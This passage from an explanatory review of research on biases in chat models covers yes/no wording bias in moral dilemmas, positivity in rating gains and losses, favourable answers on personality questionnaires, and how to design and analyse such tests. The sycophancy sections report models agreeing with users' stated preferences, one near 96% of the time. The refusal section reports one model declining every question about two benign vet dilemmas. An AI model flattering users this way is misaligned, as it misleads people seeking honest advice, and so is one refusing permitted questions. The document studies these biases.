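A further experiment in Huang's supplement weakens the result for Luna. Instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course, as Cheung and colleagues had done. For example, "Do you stay on the call?" is the opposite of "Do you leave the call?" Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numbers, and neither of the smaller figures is clearly different from zero. Its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29, so Luna showed a lean toward "no" that had not appeared with the "approve"/"oppose" wording.

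The same change made the two Claude models look worse, moving Sonnet 4.5 from −0.91 to −0.96 and Haiku 4.5 from −0.74 to −0.94. So Luna's preference for affirming may have more to do with how it handles "do you oppose?" than with affirmation in general. Newer models that score low on approve/oppose pairs may still fail when someone asks about the opposite course, which is how a person seeking advice is more likely to phrase the question.

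Huang found at least one effect clearly different from zero in each of the 23 configurations. Of the 276 effects tested, 139 were clearly different from zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. In 20 configurations, at least one effect also meets a stricter standard that corrects for the number of tests and ignores tiny effects. The three exceptions are the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort.

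### Why bias shows mainly on close calls

A biased model can look consistent if it is tested only on easy questions. Someone with a slight tendency to answer "no" will still say "yes" when asked whether to save a drowning child. A tester therefore needs to measure, without using yes/no questions, how strongly the model favours each course of action.

Huang used ratings for this. The model rates how acceptable one course is, on a scale such as 0 to 10, and rates the alternative in a separate request. Both ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and θ (theta) is the first rating minus the second. If the greater-good course gets 7 out of 10 and the alternative gets 4, θ is 0.3. Huang averaged over 24 versions of the request, varying the length of the scale, which end meant acceptable, the wording and the course in question.

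Ratings also depend on the form of the question, but less than yes/no answers do. The typical spread between equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while effects in the yes/no tests reached 0.9. Ratings can also show when a model holds an unusual view rather than misreading the scale. In one dilemma, set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99 for the greater-good option, while the other models averaged about −0.67. It rated that option acceptable whether high or low numbers meant "acceptable", and it chose the same option when it answered in its own words.

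With θ in hand, Huang fitted this formula to the yes/no answers:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same S-shaped curve that turns a difference in reward scores into a probability. The parameter m is the bias in units of stance. A negative m has the same effect as weakening the model's support for the greater-good course when endorsing it takes a "yes", and strengthening that support when endorsing it takes a "no". The parameter s describes how abruptly the model's answers change as its stance moves from against to for. When s is small, a slight preference produces a near-certain answer.

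Take an invented model with m = −0.4 and s = 0.3. On a close call with θ = 0.1, it slightly favours the greater-good course:

p₊ = σ((0.1 − 0.4) / 0.3) = σ(−1) = 0.27

p₋ = σ((0.1 + 0.4) / 0.3) = σ(1.67) = 0.84

The bias b is 0.27 − 0.84 = −0.57. The model answers "no" 73% of the time when asked whether it approves and 84% of the time when asked whether it opposes. On an easy call with θ = 0.9, the same calculation gives p₊ = 0.84 and p₋ = 0.99, so b is only −0.15. The model's susceptibility, m, is the same in both cases, but its stronger preference on the easy call overrides most of the effect.

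The average bias therefore depends on the choice of dilemmas as well as on the model, and a low average can have different causes. For GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls, so a word bias would probably have shown. The fitted m was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. (The model also has a verdict attachment of +0.22, which this fit doesn't cover.) For Gemini 3 Flash, only three dilemmas were close calls. Its average bias was also near zero, but the fit suggests a sizeable pull toward "no" that was hidden by the model's strong leanings on most dilemmas and partly offset by a pull toward the first option. Its average bias might be much larger on a set of harder dilemmas.

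The formula should predict how a model will behave on new dilemmas. Huang tested this with Haiku 4.5 by obtaining ratings for ten new stories and recording the fit's predictions before looking at any yes/no answers. The average word effect was −0.49 (predicted −0.44), and the average position effect was −0.32 (predicted −0.37). Predictions for individual stories were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For the position effect, assuming that the old average would repeat was more accurate than the formula. The fit is good for explaining why an average is high or low, but this one trial gives little reason to rely on it for a particular dilemma.

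### What reasoning changed

Many recent models can reason in writing before they answer, and the user can often set how much. Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made answers about action and inaction more consistent, and Huang's results suggest a similar improvement for the largest yes/no effects. With reasoning on, the overall bias moved toward zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5.

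Reasoning did not reduce every effect. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but barely changed the word effect. Huang tested the maximum setting about two weeks after the others, so a change in the hosted model could have contributed. GPT-5.4-mini's overall bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's overall bias hardly moved (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment on the approve/oppose questions fell from +0.42 to +0.22, a change that a tester would have missed by looking only at the overall figure.

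Models also don't always reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of requests and Sonnet 5 in 99.1%. When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning, it typically used seven, and at the maximum setting it typically used 656. A comparison labelled "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" may therefore compare two sets of answers without reasoning, so a study that finds no effect should report how many reasoning tokens the model wrote.

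### Answers in the model's own words

Letting models answer in their own words avoids bias from the yes/no format. In another part of Huang's study, the models read the dilemma and stated in their own words which single course they would take. A second model then labelled each answer as choosing the greater-good course, choosing the rule-following course or making no clear commitment. The second model only had to identify the choice in the answer, which is much easier than deciding which course is right.

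Huang had two judges from different model families label 23,035 answers from 21 of the configurations. Both judges found a clear choice in 22,471 of the answers (97.5%), and in those they always agreed on which course the answer chose. All 159 of their disagreements were about whether the answer had committed to anything. Reordering the judge's options or renaming its labels reversed none of the choices.

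Huang also read 120 of the hardest answers without seeing the judges' labels. Huang and the judges agreed almost perfectly on which course an answer had chosen. Agreement on whether it had chosen one at all was lower, at 88% with one judge and 78% with the other. Judges are therefore less reliable for measuring how often a model declines to take sides than for measuring which side it takes.

The instructions also contributed to the high rate of clear choices by telling the models that they had to decide. Free text removes the influence of answer words and labels, but the model still has to choose if the prompt demands a decision. When o1-mini could answer freely, it often avoided choosing in the footbridge dilemma.

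Stances from free text agreed well with those from ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the dilemmas, and equally well with those from the balanced yes/no forms. Three methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to agree this closely by accident, so the models seem to have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas despite the noise from the questions. But all three methods used the same story text. If a story presents one course as the default, a preference for inaction will influence the rating, the free-text answer and the balanced pair alike. Testing for that preference still requires stories with opposite defaults.

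Huang's study can't show where any of these effects come from, because it tested ten finished chat models, with no base models or copies saved partway through fine-tuning for comparison. The lean toward "no" in Sonnet 4.5 could have started at any stage of training. The dilemmas are also well known and may have been in the models' training data. The statistical uncertainty depends on the number of dilemmas, which is 18, rather than on the number of requests.

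### Choosing a format

Of the three formats, only balanced yes/no forms measure the bias itself, so they are the right choice for a tester who wants to know whether a model leans toward "no". They also suit a system that will return yes/no verdicts, because the bias will affect the verdicts its users get. Four versions of each question separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Detecting verdict attachment takes another eight with neutral labels, and Luna's results are a good reason to write the opposite question in two ways. With 20 dilemmas and ten repeats, even the eight-version test needs 1,600 requests for each model. Huang's much larger collection of yes/no and labelled forms accounted for about 90% of the 1.35 million requests.

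Ratings are better for finding out how strongly a model favours a course of action, and they show which dilemmas are close enough for a bias to appear. They also take fewer requests, but a tester can't tell from a rating difference of 0.1 what the model would do. Each model uses the scale differently, so 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Some models also sometimes decline to give a rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did this most often when the subject was assisted suicide, discussing the dilemma without giving a number.

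Free text comes closest to what people get when they ask a chatbot for advice. Huang needed 240 different prompts for each configuration, against 960 for the ratings and 7,574 for the forms with fixed answers. But judging the answers takes more work, because it requires a second model, written rules for what counts as a commitment and a person to check the unclear cases. Free text also can't measure a lean toward "no", because it removes that word from the answer. So a tester could find sensible advice in the free-text answers and still deploy the model with a yes/no question that reverses it.

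## Testing for a lean toward the positive

Chat models also have a reputation for being too positive, a description researchers use for at least four tendencies. A model may rate a good outcome as more intense than an equally large bad one, describe itself favourably on a personality questionnaire, agree with or praise the user, or judge other people and their work too kindly. A model with one of these tendencies doesn't necessarily have another, and they can conflict. For example, when a user complains about a roommate, flattering the user means blaming the roommate, but judging other people too kindly means excusing the roommate.

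### Rating gains and losses one at a time

Marks and Vollberg used small sums of money to compare good and bad outcomes of equal size. Some prompts told the model it would pick one of two shapes at random, with a 50% chance of winning a stated amount and otherwise getting nothing. The model then rated how it would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Other prompts replaced winning with losing. The 20 amounts ranged from £0.20 to £12, and each rating came from a separate request. Nine chat models each completed the task 30 times, and the researchers counted each run as a participant.

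They summarised the ratings with two curves:

rating of winning £x = β_gain × x^ρ_gain

rating of losing £x = −β_loss × x^ρ_loss

Here β is the strength of the rating at £1, and ρ describes how fast the rating grows with the amount. Winning £10 gets ten times the rating of winning £1 if ρ is 1, but only 1.4 times if ρ is 0.15.

The table shows the fitted ratings without the minus sign on losses. The £10 columns are approximate because they come from rounded values of β and ρ. Two of them exceed 50 because the curves extend beyond the scale.

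| Model | Win £1 | Lose £1 | Win £10 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7 | 13.4 | 53 | 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9 | 29.8 | 51 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.7 | 8.0 | 41 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0 | 17.2 | 27 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 27.8 | 21.3 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 26.7 | 23.0 | 39 | 34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 29 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 28 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0 | 23.3 | 38 | 33 |

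Only Llama 3.1 70B rated losing £1 more strongly than winning £1, and above about £2 it too rated gains more strongly. Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick rated the £1 gain about three times as strongly as the loss, while for GPT-5.2 the difference was about 10%. When GPT-5.2's 30 runs were fitted separately, only 15 showed a larger β for gains.

The prompts asked how the model itself would feel, so the results don't show whether a model would overestimate a customer's pleasure at a small win. Marks and Vollberg leave that question for later work.

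### Rating outcomes together and choosing between them

GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated the outcomes in two other ways. In one, each prompt included the model's earlier answers. In the other, a single prompt listed all 40 outcomes. This table shows β_gain minus β_loss, the gap at £1.

| Model | Separate requests | Earlier answers in view | All in one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | +3.7 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
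| Kimi K2.5 | +3.1 | −1.4 (not clearly different from zero) | −1.4 |

In the list, the asymmetry disappeared in GPT-5-nano and reversed in Kimi K2.5, which rated losses slightly more strongly than gains. The ratings also became almost proportional to the amounts, with ρ between 0.87 and 0.98. Marks and Vollberg then replaced the sums of money with rises and falls in a stock's price. In separate requests, both models had a clear gap of 7.2 points at a 1% move. Neither had a clear gap in the other two settings.

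However, GPT-5-nano's ratings may have become symmetrical because it stopped rating feelings. In 25 of its 30 runs on the list of sums, it gave the amount itself as the rating, such as +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. Marks and Vollberg treat these as legitimate ratings, and they may be, but copying the numbers would produce the same answers. When GPT-5-nano rated one outcome at a time with its earlier answers in view, it still rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss. The money results therefore give only modest support to the idea that comparing outcomes corrects the asymmetry.

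The models also made 90 choices between a gamble and a sure amount. A model that chose according to its separate ratings of gains and losses would accept some bets that lose money on average. Gemini 3 Flash's fitted curves put winning £1 at 38 and losing £2 at only −17, so by those ratings it should accept an even chance of one or the other. But it took only 5.6% of the gambles that were worth less on average than the sure option.

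In such choices, λ (lambda) is a standard measure of the weight people give a loss relative to an equal gain. Estimates for people are around 2, so losses count about double. If the asymmetry in the ratings carried over into choices, λ would be below 1. It ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the nine models and was below 1 only in GPT-4o-mini. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest value, but none of the formulas fit its choices well.

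This means that a tester can't predict what a model will choose from ratings it gave one at a time. It doesn't prove that the model's ratings and choices come from different valuations, because a choice always puts two outcomes side by side, and the asymmetry often weakened when the models rated outcomes side by side too.

### The same asymmetry in a base model

The only base model in the study, Llama 3.1 405B, also rated gains more strongly than losses, with an average β of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. If that result is sound, fine-tuning can't be the sole cause of the asymmetry. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have learned the asymmetry from ordinary language, where positive words are more common than negative ones. A preference among raters for agreeable answers could still have added to it.

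The paper calls the base-model result preliminary. The gap appeared in 62% of the model's 60 runs. The provider withdrew the model before the main experiment, so the data come from an earlier version of the prompt, which did not state the 50% chance. The model also completed a sentence ("the feeling rating I would give for winning £5 is") instead of answering a question.

The study didn't include a chat version of the same model either. The closest is the chat model Llama 3.1 70B, which is much smaller and was the one exception to the pattern at £1. These data therefore can't show whether fine-tuning strengthened the asymmetry, weakened it or had no effect on it.

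Anyone repeating the test should also count missing minus signs. A base model completing the sentence about losing £5 might write "40" instead of "−40", which would make losses look milder on average. The fitted ratings at £5 were +41 and −32. If the true strength were 41 on both sides, a missing sign on about one loss rating in nine would account for the difference. The published quality checks wouldn't have caught this, because they required only that a run's average rating of losses not be positive.

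### Describing itself favourably

Personality questionnaires list statements such as "I worry about things" and ask people how well each one describes them. Many of these questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and cope badly with stress). Most people would rather score low on neuroticism and high on the rest, so some skew their answers in that direction. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding.

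Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of questions per prompt. With one question per prompt, GPT-4's scores were all fairly close to the middle of the five-point scale. With 20 per prompt, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person with average scores past almost nine people in ten.

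The other models shifted in the same direction. Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations when the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten, but Llama 2 shifted by only 0.18. Within each family, the larger or newer models shifted more.

Salecha and colleagues think that the models answer more favourably once they recognise a personality test. Given five random questions from the questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. The most direct evidence is that telling GPT-4 a single question came from a Big Five survey had about the same effect as asking it five questions at once. The effect therefore can't be explained only by the model comparing its answers, because a single-question prompt gave it no other answers to compare.

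Another possible explanation is acquiescence. If GPT-4 agreed with more statements as the list grew, regardless of their content, its scores would rise on every trait measured by statements that describe someone high in that trait. The researchers tested this by rewriting the items. The average shift was 1.15 standard deviations when agreeing always raised the trait score, but fell to 0.54 when they reversed every item with a negation so that agreeing lowered the score.

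GPT-4 still shifted in the favourable direction when the items were reversed, so acquiescence can't be the whole explanation. If socially desirable responding adds D to the shift in both versions, and acquiescence adds A in the original version and subtracts A in the reversed one, then D + A = 1.15 and D − A = 0.54, which gives roughly D ≈ 0.85 and A ≈ 0.31. On these assumptions, most of the shift is socially desirable responding. But models may also handle negated statements less well, which would shrink the shift in the reversed version even without acquiescence.

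Comparing a model's answers under two ways of asking can miss favourable self-description, because a model that gives glowing answers even to isolated questions would show no change. Comparing its scores with people's scores would catch this. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports such scores for newer models, averaged over 20 repeats. GPT-5 scored 4.69 on conscientiousness, against 3.55 for people, and 2.11 on neuroticism, against 3.04. It also scored higher than people on openness and agreeableness, but it was close to the human average on extraversion (3.10 against 3.18), so its profile isn't uniformly flattering.

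Neither comparison shows that the models' answers are false, since there is no independent record of how conscientious a chatbot is. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) partly avoided this problem by having nine models play 50 invented characters with known personalities. The models answered as each character twice, once honestly and once trying to make the best possible impression.

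The instruction to impress changed the personality scores a great deal on ordinary rating scales, but much less when the models had to choose which of two equally desirable statements better described the character. An invented example is "I finish what I start" against "I make people feel at ease". Both are flattering, so choosing one doesn't make the character look better overall. The scores from this format still largely matched the personalities the researchers had assigned. However, the experiment measures how far a model can distort its answers when told to, and a model that can do this may not do it spontaneously.

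A quicker test uses statements that describe plainly virtuous or discreditable behavior. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs (2024)* describes asking a model whether statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" are true or false of it. The tester then counts the desirable answers. The desirable answer should be "false" for half the statements, or a tendency to answer "true" will look like a bias toward flattering self-descriptions.

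### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the term researchers use for a model adjusting its answers to suit the user's opinions. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured one form of it in 106 models using 20 everyday decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job offer. Each decision had two options, neither clearly right, and the model could answer only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options, so a model's preference for one over the other cancelled out.

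The simplest comparison is between "Is Willow the better choice?" and "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?" Stating the preference raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna answered "yes" to 48% of the neutral questions and about 96% of those that stated a preference, so it nearly always agreed with the user's choice, whichever option that was.

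The owner's preference is arguably a good reason for the model to call a cat's name the better one, but this defence is weaker for a choice between renting and buying a home. It also doesn't explain the results when the user hinted at a preference by adding "right?" or "maybe?" to a statement. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers across the models.

| Form of the question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" |
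|---|---|---|---|
| Is Willow the better choice? | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, with both names listed first | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| Should I go with Willow? | 71 | 54 | 75 |

Asking "Willow is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement on average, even though it suggests a preference about as clearly as "I've settled on Willow". In several model families, older releases agreed slightly more after "right?" and newer ones agreed less. Parikh suggests that the newer models respond to the form of the request, possibly because developers trained them to resist requests like it. A developer who tested only with "right?" could conclude that a model had stopped deferring to users when it still deferred to users who sounded unsure or said they had decided.

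The table also shows that the result can depend on the neutral question. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed 19 points less after "right?" than after the neutral question in the first form, 2 points less in the second and 51 points less in the third. In the second form, it said "yes" to only 2% of the neutral questions, so it could hardly agree any less. Comparing "right?" with "maybe?" avoids this problem because it needs no neutral question. Nearly every model agreed more after "maybe?" than after "right?" in all three forms.

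Some of the apparent sycophancy in older models was a habit of saying "yes". When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and balanced which letter meant "yes", the effect of adding "right?" on Qwen-2.5-72B fell from +16 points to zero. Of the 49 models that clearly agreed less after "right?", 48 still did so when answering with letters. The published check tested "right?" but not the stated preference, so a habit of saying "yes" could also account for part of the 24 points.

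Parikh also tested four open models at different stages of training. In all four, a stated preference had a larger effect on the finished model than on the base model, but the effect didn't always grow at the same stage. In Tulu 3 8B, it rose from +2 points in the base model to +20 after instruction tuning and ended at +24. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it was +19 both before and after instruction tuning, then jumped to +42 after training on preference data. The OLMo result is what one would expect if comparisons between answers teach a model to agree, while the Tulu result shows that training on example answers can produce much of the same effect.

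Only the rate of agreement is reliable in these results. A person checked 47 longer replies that began with "no" and read 24 of them as refusals or as "it depends", so the results are a poor measure of how often the models disagreed.

### Judging texts and other people

A model can also praise a text because the user likes it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested for this in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* by having a model comment on the same poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after "I really like the poem" and once after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judged which comments were more positive. The score is how often the "like" comments are more positive than the neutral ones, minus how often the "dislike" comments are. A model that ignores the user's opinion should score near zero.

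But a model that rates every poem as excellent would also have a gap near zero. To test whether a model is too positive in general, a tester needs texts of known quality, such as the research proposals in *SoundnessBench*, which are labelled high or low in soundness. The tester should report approval rates for good and bad texts separately, because a model that approves 90% of everything looks accurate when judged only on the good texts.

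Crossing the two designs separates general leniency from flattery. Suppose a model approves 70% of bad proposals by strangers and 85% of the same proposals when the user claims to have written them. The extra 15 points are flattery, while the 70% is leniency toward work in which the user has no stake. Training the model to ignore users' opinions might not reduce that leniency at all. For judgements of people, the tester can present the same conflict as told by each person in turn. A model that excuses only the person telling the story is flattering the user, and one that excuses both people in both versions is too lenient in general.

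### How a model can say "no" and still flatter

In Parikh's test, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed with almost every user who had settled on an option, but it leaned toward "no" when Huang asked it about opposite courses of action. These findings are compatible because Parikh varied the user's opinion and kept the question the same, while Huang varied the question's wording and included no opinion.

A hypothetical model answers "yes" to 20% of neutral questions about either of two options, whereas a model that consistently preferred one option would answer "yes" to 50%. After the user states a preference, the hypothetical model answers "yes" to 60%. The low starting rate reflects a lean toward "no" (or a habit of refusing), and the 40-point rise reflects deference to the user. The lean toward "no" has little effect on the size of the rise because it lowers both rates.

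Agreement doesn't always require a "yes". If a user writes "I don't think I should leave the call. Should I?", the flattering answer is "no", and a model with both tendencies will give it very readily. Tests that restrict the answer to one word also leave no room for praise. In an ordinary conversation, the same model could advise against a plan while praising the thought behind it.

### Choosing a test and a rating format

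The right test depends on what the model will do. A company that wants to predict customers' reactions should have the model rate how a customer would feel and compare its ratings with those of real customers. If the model will stand in for survey participants, the test should measure its questionnaire scores and whether they change when the survey gets longer. A model that gives advice should be tested on whether it agrees with users' opinions when they are expressed in several ways. Testing a model that screens applications or reviews papers requires examples of known quality, including plenty of bad ones.

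The number of questions in each prompt can create or remove an effect, and the direction varies. Rating outcomes together reduced the positive lean in most of Marks and Vollberg's comparisons, while answering questions together increased it in Salecha and colleagues' questionnaires. Putting everything in one prompt therefore does not reliably reduce the lean. A tester should use the format the model will be used in, and add a second format to see how much the result depends on that choice.

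The limits of a rating scale can also distort results. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 or more at almost exactly +50, the top of the scale, so it could not rate a £12 gain much higher than a £6 one. This limit can make a model look insensitive to amounts. It can't have created the gap between gains and losses, though, because it lowered the ratings of gains, and losses of the same size still averaged only about −26. Marks and Vollberg have not yet repeated the test with a wider scale. On a five-point questionnaire, a model that already scores 4.69 can rise by at most 0.31, so a test that measures only the rise will find little bias even if the model's self-image is extremely favourable. Reporting the starting scores as well as the change makes such cases visible.

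Sample answers in the instructions may also influence the ratings. The list prompt for sums of money included an example with the ratings 20, −15 and 8, two of which are positive, including the largest in magnitude. The asymmetry disappeared or reversed in that format anyway, so the example evidently didn't produce a strong lean toward gains. A new test could easily reverse the example's signs in half the prompts to check whether the models' ratings shift in the same direction.

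## Sampling a model as if it were a group of participants

A psychology experiment usually tests many people, and its results extend to other people like them. An experiment on a language model often tests one model many times, so the researcher has to decide what counts as a participant. Marks and Vollberg counted 30 runs of the same model as 30 participants. Another study might count the characters a model plays, or different models, and this choice determines what the results describe.

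### What can stand in for a participant

Repeated runs differ because chat models usually choose each token with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token. Thirty runs of the same prompt at temperature 1 are thirty samples from the same probability distribution.

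| What varies | What the results extend to |
|---|---|
| The run (the same prompt, sent again) | Further answers from this model to this prompt |
| The wording | Other wordings of the same story |
| The item | Other stories of the same kind |
| The persona ("You are a 58-year-old nurse") | Other characters of that kind, as this model plays them |
| The model | Other models, if the ones tested are typical |

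A confidence interval reflects only the sources of variation in the sample. Marks and Vollberg found a gap of 24.3 points between Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of gains and losses, with a 95% interval from 23.6 to 24.9. This is a fairly precise estimate of the gap in another set of runs with the same prompt. But because all 30 runs used the same wording, the interval doesn't measure how much the gap would change if the prompt asked how "pleased" the model would be rather than how "happy".

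Personas make a model's answers more varied, but all of that variety comes from one model's associations with the persona's description. Five hundred answers from a model playing a nurse show how that model portrays nurses, and only data from real nurses can show whether the portrayal is accurate.

Claims about chat models in general need to be tested on a range of models. Models from one developer are not independent, because they probably share training data and methods. Huang's 23 configurations come from ten models and three developers. If every Claude model in a test favours the last option, the preference may have a single origin, and counting it once per model would exaggerate the evidence.

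### Why 18,000 requests are not 18,000 observations

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 requests about each of 18 dilemmas. Half the requests ask whether the model approves of a course of action, and half ask whether it opposes that action. A consistent model would answer "no" half the time, whatever its views. This model answers "no" 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across dilemmas.

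If each dilemma counts as one observation, the standard error is 0.3 / √18 = 0.071. With 18 observations, a 95% interval extends 2.11 standard errors either side of 0.60, from 0.45 to 0.75. This includes 0.50, so the tester hasn't shown that the model leans toward "no".

If each request counts as one observation, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 18,000) = 0.0037 and the interval is 0.60 ± 0.007, which makes the same answers look like overwhelming evidence of a lean.

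The narrow interval is roughly right for predicting how the model would answer the same 18 dilemmas again. But the claim that "this model leans toward 'no' in moral dilemmas" also covers dilemmas the tester didn't use, so it needs the wide interval. Sending more requests barely narrows the wide interval, as the table shows for the same invented model.

| Dilemmas | Requests per dilemma | Total requests | 95% interval |
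|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,000 | 18,000 | ±0.15 |
| 18 | 10 | 180 | ±0.16 |
| 72 | 10 | 720 | ±0.08 |

Huang has 1.35 million answers but uses the dilemma as the unit of analysis. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 18 dilemmas at random from the original 18, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. This method is somewhat overconfident with so few dilemmas. In Huang's simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average and 63% in the worst case. Intervals calculated like the ±0.15 above did a little better, at 92.6% on average. With 18 dilemmas, a result whose interval barely excludes zero is therefore weak evidence.

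The effective sample may be even smaller than 18, because Huang's list contains only 12 distinct stories, some of them in both action and omission versions. If two versions of a story tend to produce the same bias, the effective sample is closer to 12, which would widen the interval in the invented example to ±0.19.

### 2.9 million answers from 220 scenarios

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and collected 2,887,500 responses. They started with 220 handwritten scenario templates, such as a craftsman estimating the average weight of a tool. They filled the blanks in each template in 25 ways and wrote each resulting scenario at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. Twenty-five models answered these prompts at one temperature, and the other 20 at four.

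Each bias has only 20 to 40 templates. Replacing a hammer with a wrench leaves the scenario nearly the same, so the sample size for a general claim about one of these biases is the number of templates, not the number of prompts.

The level of detail in a prompt can affect how much bias a test finds. The shortest prompts gave little more than the task, and the most detailed added true background information. More detail reduced availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, by up to 14.9%. But it increased overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character rather than their circumstances, by up to 8.8%. If a system gives the model full case notes, a test with short prompts could therefore overstate availability bias and understate overattribution. Testers should match the level of detail to the intended use and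 try at least one other level.

Part of such a change may occur because the task itself has changed. In one of the paper's examples, someone remembers a friend's story about a frightening flight and must judge whether flying or driving is safer. Background information with accident rates would supply the answer.

Across the models, between 17.8% and 57.3% of responses were consistent with a bias, but these figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. In another example, people start laughing as you enter a room, and you can take it as good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so random answers would be counted as biased 67% of the time. Asking about the flight with and without the friend's story would show how much the story changed the answer.

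### Answers that barely vary

GPT-4o never answered "yes" to 1,000 requests about pushing the man off the footbridge. Such agreement among 1,000 people would be remarkable, but 1,000 answers from one model are a single finding about one prompt.

Even at temperature 1, a model often gives the same rating every time it is asked a question. Huang sent each rating question several times, and in 40% of cases every repeat produced the same rating. This share ranged from 9.5% to 78.5% across configurations. In the typical configuration, about 10% of the variation among equivalent versions of a question came from randomness between repeats, and the rest came from differences between the versions.

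Too little variation makes results look more certain than they are. When repeated samples are almost identical, nearly any difference between two prompts will be statistically significant on a standard test, even if it comes from a change as small as an added comma. When a model stands in for survey participants, uniform answers also understate how much people disagree.

The remedy is to use more stories and wordings instead of more repeats. Raising the temperature makes word choice more random but doesn't add points of view, and it may produce answers that the model's users would never see. Human-feedback fine-tuning may help make the answers uniform by favouring high-scoring ones, but testing this requires the base model.

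### Stories the model may have read before

Published test materials can end up in a model's training data, sometimes along with an article explaining what the test is for. A model that has learned the "correct" response to a famous bias test will look less biased than it is, while one that has learned how people usually respond will look more human. Huang kept 19 of the 20 published stories word for word, which allows comparison with human answers but makes it plausible that the stories were in the training data.

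Writing new stories is the best protection against a model's earlier exposure to published ones, and comparing the two kinds shows whether exposure matters. Huang tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten additional stories, five from published collections and five that Huang wrote about uses of AI. The average effect of the answer word was −0.48 on the published stories and −0.49 on the new ones. Haiku's lean toward "no" therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether it has seen a story before, although a comparison with only five stories of each kind could easily miss a moderate difference.

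Changing names and places in a published story is a weaker remedy, because the model may still recognise the plot. The tester can keep some published stories to compare with earlier work, as long as they report those results separately.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Two of Huang's stories involve a vet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off refused all of the more than 6,000 yes/no questions about them, while GPT-5.6-Luna answered every one. Refusals also depended on a model's settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating requests about the vet in two configurations and none in a third, which had a manual reasoning budget. Huang left both stories out of the main comparison so that it covered the same 18 dilemmas for every model.

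How a tester handles refusals can change the result. Suppose a model answers "no" 60 times and "yes" 30 times, and refuses 10 times. Dropping the refusals gives 67% "no", counting them as "no" gives 70%, and counting them as a separate outcome gives 60%. Dropping them also tends to remove the cases where the model is most cautious, which can make it look more willing to act than it is in actual use. The safest approach is to report refusals separately for each story and show whether counting them differently changes the conclusion.

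In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude sometimes answered only after the tester told them to choose. Such answers belong in a separate column because the model is responding to a different prompt from the one people saw. The study also shows the risk of using one answer per question. One of its tables gives ChatGPT's response to the footbridge dilemma as "1 (100%)" beside percentages from 610 people, but a model that refuses to push the man only 60% of the time would usually produce the same entry.

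Some answers are counted as missing only because the program that reads them fails to recognize them. Huang's strictest program failed to read 2,400 of 6,912 yes/no answers from Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning. All but one of these contained a clear answer, but with extra formatting and a full stop. The program failed more often on close calls, where yes–no bias is usually largest, so dropping these answers could have made the model look less biased. Huang reports results from both strict and lenient readings. Testers can catch this kind of error by reading a sample of the rejected answers.

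### Earlier answers left in view

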